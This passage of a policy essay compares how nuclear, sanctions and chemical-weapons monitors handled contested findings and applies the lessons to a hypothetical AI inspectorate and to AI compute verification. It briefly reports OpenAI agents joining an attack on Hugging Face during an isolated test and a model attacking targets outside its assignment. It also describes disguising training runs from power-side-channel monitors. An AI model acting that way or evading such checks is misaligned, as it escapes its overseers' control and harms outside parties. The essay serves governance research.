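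Either way, the public had to rely on a short statement that one official had chosen to issue, while governments could have looked at the records behind it. The head of an AI inspectorate might similarly publish a true statement that leaves out an ambiguous measurement.

### What independent analysts found

NORSAR examined the Kazakh data and published its results on 19 February. It found a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nur. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they might be in an explosion. But natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim, as Liang reports. Its conclusion is much more cautious than Yeaw's, though both draw on the same signal.

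NPR (2026) reported that the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis checked public seismic data for that day before Yeaw gave the time, and saw no sign of an explosion near the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible traces.

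Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who previously worked at the IDC, tried to recover signals that its routine processing had missed. The usual software looks for a sudden rise in ground movement above the background noise. Kitov used recordings of 76 known events as templates and searched for similar wave patterns, including some too weak for the usual software to detect. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports 30 candidate events in the wider region over three days, including 12 on 22 June.

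Kitov singled out none of the twelve as a nuclear test. Twenty of the thirty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and he thinks this timing points mostly to mining and other industry. The candidates came from automatic processing, so analysts would still have to review them. When he wrote, Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test, so his survey of weak tremors in the region did not test the claim about 09:18.

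A detail in his study suggests that a release rule should cover raw data as well as finished reports. The IDC's Reviewed Event Bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38, more than an hour after the alleged test. A government that read only the bulletin would have found no trace of the 09:18 signals. To find them, it would have needed the raw data from Kazakhstan and someone who knew how to search it.

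Even governments with both may not speak up. The signatories had been able to examine the Kazakh recordings since June 2020, but no government publicly accused China over them until 2026. By then an inspection would have been less useful. One of the best indicators of an underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons hit calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so practically none would remain after more than five years.

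### How small an explosion the network can identify

The dispute continued because the signal was so weak. More than 100 CTBTO facilities detected North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test within hours, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). Seismologists can also identify medium-sized earthquakes near Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake there resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of Chinese nuclear tests.

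A magnitude 2.75 event is much harder to detect. Kitov estimates that the IDC's bulletin is complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in wave size, so the 2020 signal was about 18 times smaller than a magnitude 4 signal.

A common formula for explosions packed tightly into hard rock, based on Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan, connects magnitude to yield:

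magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

It gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for 500 tonnes of TNT. For a magnitude of 2.75, it gives a yield of only about 5 tonnes, which is within the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that Osugi attributes to NORSAR.

If China muffled the explosion, the true yield would have been larger than it appeared. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, a cavity in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and the largest recorded reduction, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70. NORSAR's range would then mean a real explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes in hard rock. Experts disagree about which figure suits Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider its salt lake suitable for muffling a test, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. The weak signal could therefore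 have come from a natural tremor, a small conventional blast or a nuclear test of several hundred tonnes.

SWP takes the American claim more seriously than NORSAR does, though it also calls the evidence inconclusive. It interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the signals are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which counts against this interpretation because a cavity collapses where the explosion was. However, the locations of such weak signals are very uncertain. At a distance of 720 kilometres, a 3-degree error in the measured direction of the waves moves the estimated source by about 38 kilometres. Osugi also notes that both published locations are more than 100 kilometres from the test site, which weakens the American case unless the locations are wrong.

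Muffling a larger test would be much harder. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would require a cavity about 43 metres in radius and the removal of some 335,000 cubic metres of rock. Gas might also leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. The network could therefore miss small tests, which can help to improve a weapon's safety or design, but it would be much less likely to miss a full-scale programme.

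The CTBTO can lower its detection threshold in places it knows well. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, cited by Liang, suggests that comparing new events with past explosions at known test sites might reveal explosions of a few tons. But more sensitive methods also pick up more mining blasts and small earthquakes, which analysts then have to explain. An AI inspectorate would face a similar trade-off if it tried to detect a large training run spread across many small sites.

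### What would settle a weak signal

Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the sensor network "was never meant to stand alone". The treaty also provides for confidence-building measures, formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections, but states cannot use these until it enters into force. China and the United States are among the countries whose ratification is still needed, so each has helped to block procedures that could test its own version of events.

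The technical work has continued. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect muffled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, with one team playing the inspectors and another the inspected state, Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant. As of December 2026, neither the US nor China has published evidence that would settle the dispute over Lop Nur.

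Shared data have still made it harder for either government to control the accepted account of an event. Without the Kazakh recordings, other countries would have had to choose between an American claim of near certainty and a Chinese claim of complete innocence. In 1979, they had to rely on Washington's account. NORSAR could reject both claims, even though Norway is an American ally. In 1997 and 2026, the shared records mainly restrained a powerful state that was making an accusation, whereas arguments for automatic release usually focus on a powerful state that wants to bury a finding. This protection might appeal to China in an AI agreement, since China would expect American intelligence agencies to accuse it.

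Equal access to the data did not let other governments turn the Russian stations back on or enter a tunnel at Lop Nur. An AI inspectorate that sent every meter reading to every party would have the same weakness if the operator could disconnect the meter without consequences, or if no party could demand a visit after an ambiguous reading.

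## What happens when findings need approval before release

Russia could switch off its monitoring stations, but it could not stop other governments from noticing that they were off. The United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea had less protection against suppression. Any of the fifteen governments on the Security Council could hold up their reports, and in 2024 Russia ended their work by vetoing the renewal of their mandate.

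### How the North Korea panel reported

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to investigate violations. The panel delivered twenty reports over fifteen years, usually two a year, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). The last was 615 pages long. Governments used the reports to improve their customs and export controls, and companies used them to avoid doing business with sanctions evaders.

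The experts were supposed to be independent, but the panel always included one from each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) and one each from Japan and South Korea. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, explains that any Council member can object to a candidate for a panel like this without giving a reason. The experts work as consultants on temporary contracts, so one who wants another term has reason not to anger a government that could object.

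Each report went first to a sanctions committee, then to the Council and finally to the public. For the panel's last year, the Council asked for the final report to reach the committee by 2 February 2024 and the Council by 8 March, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Expert Panel Overseeing Sanctions* (2023). That gave governments five weeks to react to the findings before the report went to the Council. The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council. It decides by consensus, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*, and a single member can put a proposed decision on hold, normally for up to six months.

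Neither the committee nor a government could order the experts to change a sentence, but a specialist whom Kapoor consulted described pressure to weaken or strengthen claims as "common", especially from the permanent members. A government that can block publication has little need for the power to edit, because it can wait for the experts to make the changes themselves.

### China's objections in 2011

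The panel's 2010 report took six months to appear, according to Security Council Report's *Insights on Iran and DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions* (2011). On 27 January 2011 the panel gave the committee a special report accusing North Korea of violating the sanctions on its nuclear programme. Diplomats told the Reuters journalist Charbonneau that China had told other Council members it would block the report's publication and its transfer to the full Council (*China blocks U.N. report on N.Korea nuclear breaches*). The diplomats found this odd because one of the report's authors was Chinese.

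Blocking the transfer kept the report from the 177 countries that belonged to the UN at the time but were not on the Council. The Council's members had already received it through the committee.

The panel's next annual report was due in May. Many Council members wanted to publish it quickly, but China asked for more time to study it, according to Security Council Report (2011). The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis says in *Assessing the DPRK Panel of Experts* (38 North, 2012) that the Chinese expert refused to sign the report, so it remained a draft that the UN could not release. The National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation, instead attributes the failure to publish to disagreement within the sanctions committee (*UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report*). Both explanations may be correct, since China could stop the report either on the panel or in the committee.

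The report soon leaked to an American magazine, so China did not keep its contents secret. But other governments could dismiss an unsigned draft more easily than an official document.

The 2012 report did come out. It described six large launch vehicles on which North Korea had paraded a new missile, but it did not mention China's role in exporting them, even though they looked identical to a Chinese company's model. 38 North reports a rumour that China had made this omission its condition for letting the report appear. The rumour is unconfirmed, but a rule that automatically published final reports would not have prevented such a bargain.

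Permanent members also held up reports on other countries. In June 2011 Russia blocked one that accused Iran of shipping weapons to Syria, and a Russian diplomat objected to "unverified or politicized information", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Release of Iran Report* (2011). China had earlier blocked a report on Sudan.

Rwanda could not prevent publication in 2012, when UN experts accused it of violating an arms embargo by supporting rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It objected, but it had no seat on the Security Council. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others then suspended aid. Kapoor contrasts Rwanda with the permanent members, which can use their vetoes to restrain reporting about themselves or their partners. The approval procedure therefore protected states according to their position on the Council, regardless of the quality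 of the evidence against them.

### Russia's changes in 2018

In August 2018 the panel reported that North Korea was continuing its nuclear and missile programmes and violating limits on its trade. Russia blocked the report's publication at the end of the month. DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* cites a diplomatic source who said Russia disputed a finding that North Korea had exceeded its oil import limit for the year. Karen Pierce, the British ambassador and president of the Council at the time, replied that the panel was independent.

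The panel then amended the report. Anonymous diplomats quoted by RFE/RL said that the new version left out some references to Russians accused of breaching the sanctions and several paragraphs about Russian oil trade. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, criticised the experts for "caving to Russian pressure" and asked them to release the original (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). The original had described a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of petroleum between ships.

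The United States objected to publishing the amended report, as Nichols (2018) reported for Reuters, and the UN published neither version. The need for consensus had let Russia weaken the text and then let the United States block it. Journalists learned about the changes only because diplomats who had read both versions told them. If the experts had agreed to the changes before sending anything to the committee, there would have been no earlier version to compare.

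The panel handled disagreement more openly in 2021, when the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. Readers could see both the finding and the objection. Green and colleagues describe this as highly unusual.

### The veto in 2024

Russia and China voted to renew the panel's mandate in March 2022 and March 2023. By 2023, however, confidentiality was in dispute. One of the panel's reports leaked that year before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials questioned whether the experts respected the rules. At the 2023 renewal, the American representative also acknowledged concerns about leaks.

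Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the Chinese and Russian positions in the negotiations over the next renewal, which began in March 2024. China wanted to drop the midterm report and require the committee to endorse a report before the Council could receive it. This would have formalized the committee's control over the findings. Russia proposed that the sanctions themselves expire every year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let it end them with a single veto.

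The United States, which was drafting the resolution, rejected most of these demands but offered to make the midterm report confidential. The panel would have briefed all UN members on it orally. On 28 March, thirteen countries voted for the draft, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The panel stopped work on 30 April.

Russia told the Council that Western states wanted to use the panel to "channel unfounded insinuations" against it, according to a UN record of the meeting. But Russia also had a practical reason to reduce scrutiny, because it was importing North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine in breach of the sanctions. Green and colleagues report that many diplomats concluded Russia had intended to veto the renewal all along. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* records the American view that Russia had insisted on "completely unacceptable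 conditions".

### Would automatic publication have saved the findings?

Automatic publication would probably have put the 2011 and 2018 reports on the public record. In 2018 Russia could protect itself by delaying one report, and it went on supporting the panel for five more years. Without that option, it might have used its veto to end the panel sooner, though this is harder to judge.

At least three of the panel's reports, the two from 2011 and the one from August 2018, were never officially published. At two reports a year, these represent eighteen months of work. Automatic publication would therefore have prevented more reports than it saved if it had brought the veto forward by more than eighteen months. This rough estimate assumes that all reports were equally valuable, which they were not, and leaves out anything the experts softened in the reports that did appear.

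The 2024 negotiations give some reason to doubt that publication was decisive, because Russia vetoed the draft even after the United States offered less publicity. Russia's interests had changed more than the panel's procedures had. It had voted for tougher sanctions in 2017, but by 2024 it needed North Korean ammunition, and fourteen other governments would still have learned about the shipments from confidential reports.

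The panel was vulnerable mainly because its mandate expired every year. A permanent member could close it by voting against renewal, without persuading anyone or breaking any rule. The European anti-torture committee, by contrast, works under a standing treaty, so a government that dislikes its reports can leave the treaty but cannot abolish the committee for everyone else.

The trigger for publication would also have mattered. A rule that released every signed report would have failed in 2011, because the Chinese expert did not sign. Releasing the current text on a fixed date, with any objections attached, would have worked.

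### The replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. Its members are the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) together with South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Since Russia and China are not members, they cannot block its reports.

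| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A Security Council mandate, renewed each year | An agreement among eleven governments |
| Who could stop a report | Any of the committee's fifteen members | The participating governments |
| Output | Twenty reports in fifteen years | Three reports in its first two years |
| Main weakness | Governments it accused could obstruct it | Governments it accuses can call it partisan |

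The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second in October 2025, on hacking and remote IT workers. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026) followed on 16 September. The team estimated that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that these workers earned the country $450 million to $800 million in 2025. UN sanctions required every country to send such workers home by 2019.

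The team estimated that there were 20,000 to 70,000 workers in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, together about 98% of the total at either end of the range. The report also describes North Koreans making military drones in a Russian factory, and a student visa scheme that the Russian government created to disguise workers. The UN panel would have needed the consent of both accused governments to publish this.

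38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) had warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade, or on Russia while the United States was seeking a ceasefire in Ukraine. It also pointed out that the Russian and Chinese experts had given the old panel a "challenge function". Their objections were often inconvenient, but a finding that survived them was more persuasive. The September report does not go easy on either country, but no Russian or Chinese expert tested its figures.

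The team has partly made up for this by consulting the accused, notifying 35 countries before publication and printing replies that contained new, substantive information. But besides open sources, it relies on intelligence from its member governments that outsiders cannot check. The estimates are also very uncertain, since the upper figure is almost three times the lower. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave the total as "around 100,000", so many readers will have seen only the top of the range.

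North Korea called the report illegal. In late October, the eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement that drew on the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, and North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

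North Korea's reaction was predictable, and the views of neutral governments matter more. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give the team less authority than a UN body. It suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining how it works. The participating governments apparently recognise the problem, because in MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* on the September report they asked the Council to restore the old panel with its original structure, which would also restore Russia and China's power over publication.

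The panel's replacement suggests that suppressed findings can still come out if several capable governments collect their own evidence. Sanctions monitors could use satellite images, shipping records, company registers and interviews. A similar coalition monitoring AI would have much less to publish, because few governments could independently observe what happened inside a foreign data centre.

### The Douma investigation

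The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, faced a dispute over whether its officials had suppressed dissent among staff. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Rescue workers and Western governments blamed a chemical attack, but Syria and Russia said rebels had staged it. A week later the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian government sites.

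An OPCW fact-finding mission reached Syria in mid-April. Its task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. It collected samples, interviewed witnesses and examined two gas cylinders found in separate apartment buildings. The position of the cylinders mattered because it could show whether they had been dropped from the air, and only the government and its allies had aircraft.

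In its interim report of 6 July 2018, the OPCW recorded no nerve agent but said that the significance of chlorinated chemicals in some samples was still unclear. Later that year the mission consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

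In May 2019 a group of academics critical of Western accounts of the war published a leaked document headed "Engineering Assessment". In it, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson wrote that he thought the two cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. He had dated it 27 February, two days before the OPCW published its final report, which left out his assessment. WikiLeaks published an internal email in November and five more documents in December.

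### The charge of suppression and the OPCW's reply

Critics argued that the OPCW had suppressed evidence that did not suit Western governments. The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, convened a panel that reviewed the case in October 2019. In *Analytical Points* (Courage Foundation, 2019), the panel objected that witnesses had given two opposing accounts and that only the one supporting a chemical attack had contributed to the conclusions. It also said that the mission had interviewed twice as many people in an unnamed country as in Damascus, and that the OPCW had excluded many of the inspectors who worked on the case.

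According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He rejected the label of whistleblower and asked for science and engineering to settle the matter.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, had said in 2019 that the mission left out the assessment because it dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had sent it to a new team set up to identify perpetrators. This explanation is plausible but not entirely satisfying, because the final report also discussed how the cylinders had reached their positions, and a reader would have wanted to know that an inspector disagreed.

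The OPCW replied to the leaks in February 2020 with its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality*, which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and a second dissenter "Inspector B". According to the inquiry, Inspector A was not a formal member of the mission and played a minor supporting role. He stopped working on the case seven months before the final report and never saw much of the later evidence, including the outside experts' assessments. He had commissioned a university study against his team leader's instructions and handed over confidential files on a USB drive.

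Inspector B helped draft the interim report but stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for fieldwork. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The inquiry found that both men had broken their secrecy obligations, though it could not establish who leaked the assessment. According to the Daily Herald, Arias said they were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

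The inquiry helps establish how much Inspector A knew, but it did not test his engineering analysis. Whether he used a private email account is irrelevant to that analysis of how a cylinder landed on a roof. His conclusion is weaker because he lacked access to later evidence, although the OPCW decided who would see that evidence. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, but the inquiry was partly internal because the OPCW's Deputy Director-General was the senior investigating officer. Both inspectors refused to cooperate.

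The leaked email also supports a less dramatic account. Inspector B complained in June 2018 that colleagues had edited a draft of the interim report to overstate the evidence for chlorine. The version published two weeks later omitted the disputed claim, and the OPCW says he confirmed his agreement with it in writing. His objection seems to have worked, at least at that stage. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), a sceptical review of the leaks, treats such disagreements as a normal part of writing a report and adds that the inspector's supporters had presented his claims as fact for weeks before anyone published the documents.

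In January 2023, the OPCW's new team published its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. The team reviewed samples, witness statements and computer models of the impacts. It also considered and rejected the possibility that someone had staged the scene. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

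This is the most thorough official examination of the evidence, and it contradicts the leaked assessment. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that the authorities had pressured them into giving investigators false testimony. Some of the accounts that critics accused the OPCW of neglecting may therefore have been coerced. Even so, it is unreasonable for an inspectorate to leave a technical dissent out of the record.

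### Would working papers have settled it?

Publishing the technical papers in March 2019 would probably have helped. The OPCW gave only a summary of the outside experts' work, and two months later Henderson's detailed argument for the opposite conclusion leaked. Engineers could examine his reasoning but not the full calculations that were supposed to refute it. If the OPCW had released both, engineers could have compared the assumed height of the fall, the strength of the roofs and the damage to the cylinders, and the leak would have lost most of its news value.

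Releasing everything would have been a mistake. Draft reports contain sentences that their writers later drop for good reasons, and campaigners on either side could have quoted these as the hidden truth. Inspectors who expected their emails to become public might also have stopped putting objections in writing. Inspector B's written objection seems to have improved the interim report. Witnesses would have faced the greatest danger, because many still lived under the Syrian government and interview records could have identified those who contradicted it.

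Even publishing the right papers would not have ended the political argument. The 2023 report was much more detailed, but neither Syria nor Russia changed its position. In April 2020 the Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020) sent the organisation a list of questions about the leak inquiry and asked it to publish them on its website. An accused government can use each new document to raise more questions. Publication was more likely to help undecided governments and scientists.

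Inspectors at an AI inspectorate could disagree in the same way. One might believe that 30 million unexplained chip-hours went into a training run, while another might attribute them to ordinary customer use. If the inspectorate released only the majority's conclusion, the dissenting calculation would look like a suppressed truth once it leaked, even if it was wrong.

### Who decides what AI evaluators publish

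Organisations that test AI models today generally depend on the developer for access, which gives the developer some influence over what they publish. METR, an American non-profit, described one such arrangement in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Readers could take the approval into account, but they could not tell what, if anything, it had changed.

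METR's report of 26 August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was more embarrassing for OpenAI. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI released its own account on the same day. This shows that a company may let an outsider publish damaging findings, but OpenAI could no longer have kept the incident secret, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. An evaluator that discovered a problem with no outside victim would have less leverage.

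The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but developers choose whether to give it early access to their models. In May 2024 it published test results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so the public learned what kinds of weakness existed but not whose models had them. On 28 September 2026 it published results that named the model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

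OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 25 days before these results came out. The delay may reflect only the time needed to analyse the results and remove details that could help attackers, but it meant that customers could start using the model before the public could read the government testers' findings. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers as well as companies could have reasons to hold a report back.

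Auditors may have even less freedom to publish. The voluntary White House accord calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but is legally unenforceable. In financial auditing, the public normally sees a short opinion while the auditor's working papers stay private. If AI audits worked the same way, an auditor could tell a company's directors about a dangerous weakness without telling anyone else.

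California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets frontier developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the safety documents they must publish. The developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, though not what it said, and the original is preserved in case an authority later has grounds to demand it.

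Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a visiting tester would miss, such as a safety result that changed between drafts. But this access does not include a right to publish what the evaluator finds. If the evaluator's contract requires the company's approval, the company will be able to hold a report until its authors change it, much as Russia could in 2018. The evaluator would be harder to silence if the contract at least allowed a public statement that the company had refused approval.

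## Which AI monitoring data can be shared without exposing model or compute secrets

An evaluator free to publish anything would still have to decide what it could safely release. An AI inspectorate under an automatic release rule would face the same problem, because rivals could learn how to train a model from the same records that best prove how a company trained one. The risk varies greatly between kinds of data.

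| Data | What they prove | What a rival could learn | Likely sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How much computing power a site has | The largest training run the site could support, and where to attack it | Moderate, but high for military sites |
| Power records | When the chips were busy and, at high resolution, what kind of work they did | Running times from slow readings, possibly a model's design from very fast ones | Low to high |
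| Network traffic | What entered or left the site, or passed between chips | Customers' messages, the model's answers and values from inside the computation | High |
| Training records | Which jobs ran, on what data and for how long | The training method | Very high |
| Model weights | Which model the inspectors tested | Everything, because the rival could run the model itself | Highest |
| Evaluation results | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | How advanced the model is | Low for a pass or fail, high for full transcripts |

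### What a chip register gives away

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume a utilisation of 40%, meaning that they average 40% of their peak speed. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

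Anyone with the register and the running time can do this calculation. A rival would have to guess the utilisation, but guesses from 30% to 50% give totals from 0.77 × 10²⁶ to 1.28 × 10²⁶.

The rival could then estimate the size of the model from only a chip count and a number of days. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers a model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the developer followed an old rule of thumb and used 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have roughly 900 billion parameters and be trained on 18 trillion tokens. Developers often depart from that rule, so the estimate could be far off.

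A certified answer would give the rival much less information. If the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, an answer of "above the limit" would not reveal how many chips were used, how long the run lasted or how far it exceeded the cap.

The inspectorate could not determine compliance in this case from the register and running time alone, because at 39% utilisation the same chips would finish just under the limit. It would also need to know how efficiently the chips worked, and that information comes from more sensitive records.

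The parties could make a register less revealing by distributing only national totals. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that location-reporting chips might give only a general area. Either change would make it harder for other governments to check a particular site.

### Power readings

Hourly readings of a data centre's power use show little beyond when the site was busy, but more frequent readings reveal more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They took 10 million readings a second while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program.

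Gargiulo and Kulp's software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, ordinary use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training stands out mainly because the chip pauses its other calculations to update the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, all of which slowed the training, by 28% to 69%. Their improved software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until an extra check raised that to at least 98%.

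A fast probe could also help a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even text that users had typed. But an inspectorate may not need such detailed recordings, because Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second and that accuracy barely fell when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256. Slower recordings should reveal less to a rival, although the study did not test how much a rival could still recover.

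In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's supply current while it did the work its operator had declared, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment was small, using one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters.

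At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and an inspectorate could combine readings from many chips. Even so, sending every alarm to every party would probably make the real violations hard to find.

Kimpson's method also depends on who makes the reference recording of the declared work. If the recording includes undeclared training, the software can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. A government that received only the alarms could not discover this. It would also need the reference recording, which is a detailed electrical record of the operator's normal work.

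*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place. A single meter for a whole data centre would reveal less about each chip, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has tested this idea only on power readings from a mathematical model.

### Network traffic

Traffic into and out of a data centre includes customers' questions, the model's answers and sometimes the model itself. Traffic between chips reveals even more, because it contains the numbers the chips are calculating with. No company could reasonably agree to send recordings of either to sixty governments.

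*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the inspectorate only hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file.

In one design, a device on the data centre's outside connection calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspectorate, while the operator keeps the traffic. When the inspectorate challenges a sample of the hashes, the operator has to produce the matching originals inside a secure facility. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectorate and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The two sides do not need a processor that both trust, which was also the aim of Simmons's linked channels for treaty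 monitoring.

The inspectorate would need to check only a little of the traffic. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of uncovering at least one false record, however many records there were. The operator would have to store all the originals for as long as the agreement required.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would monitor only the data centre's outside connection, so an operator could still run an undeclared job inside but would struggle to get the results out.

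### Training records, weights and test results

Training records are the strongest evidence of what happened in a run, but they also show which data the developer used, in what order and with what settings. A rival could continue the training from the saved snapshots.

The finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are more sensitive still. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The inspectorate rarely needs its own copy. It can show that it tested the model a company sells by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use, provided someone trustworthy calculates both.

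A pass or fail result on an evaluation reveals little about a model, while detailed scores show how far its developer has progressed. A transcript of a biological weapons test might contain usable instructions, and the questions can be dangerous too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that writing such a test may require knowledge of biological weapons. A developer who knows the questions could also train a model to pass the test. Sending full results to every party could therefore spread the knowledge the test was meant to detect and make the test useless.

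### Why seismic records are easier to share

Distance removes most of the secrets from a seismic recording, but nothing comparable removes them from a training log. Waves that reach a station hundreds of kilometres from an underground explosion reveal very little about the device's design, and a host country gains little by withholding its readings when other countries' instruments record the same waves.

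The test-ban network's air samples are a closer comparison, because they can reveal something about how a nuclear device works, and the stations that stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa accident were the ones that collect them. A government may tolerate constant monitoring until the data start to reveal something it wants to hide. Most evidence about an AI training run reveals sensitive information, so an AI inspectorate would need technical methods for sharing proof without exposing secrets.

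### Committing to records and re-running samples

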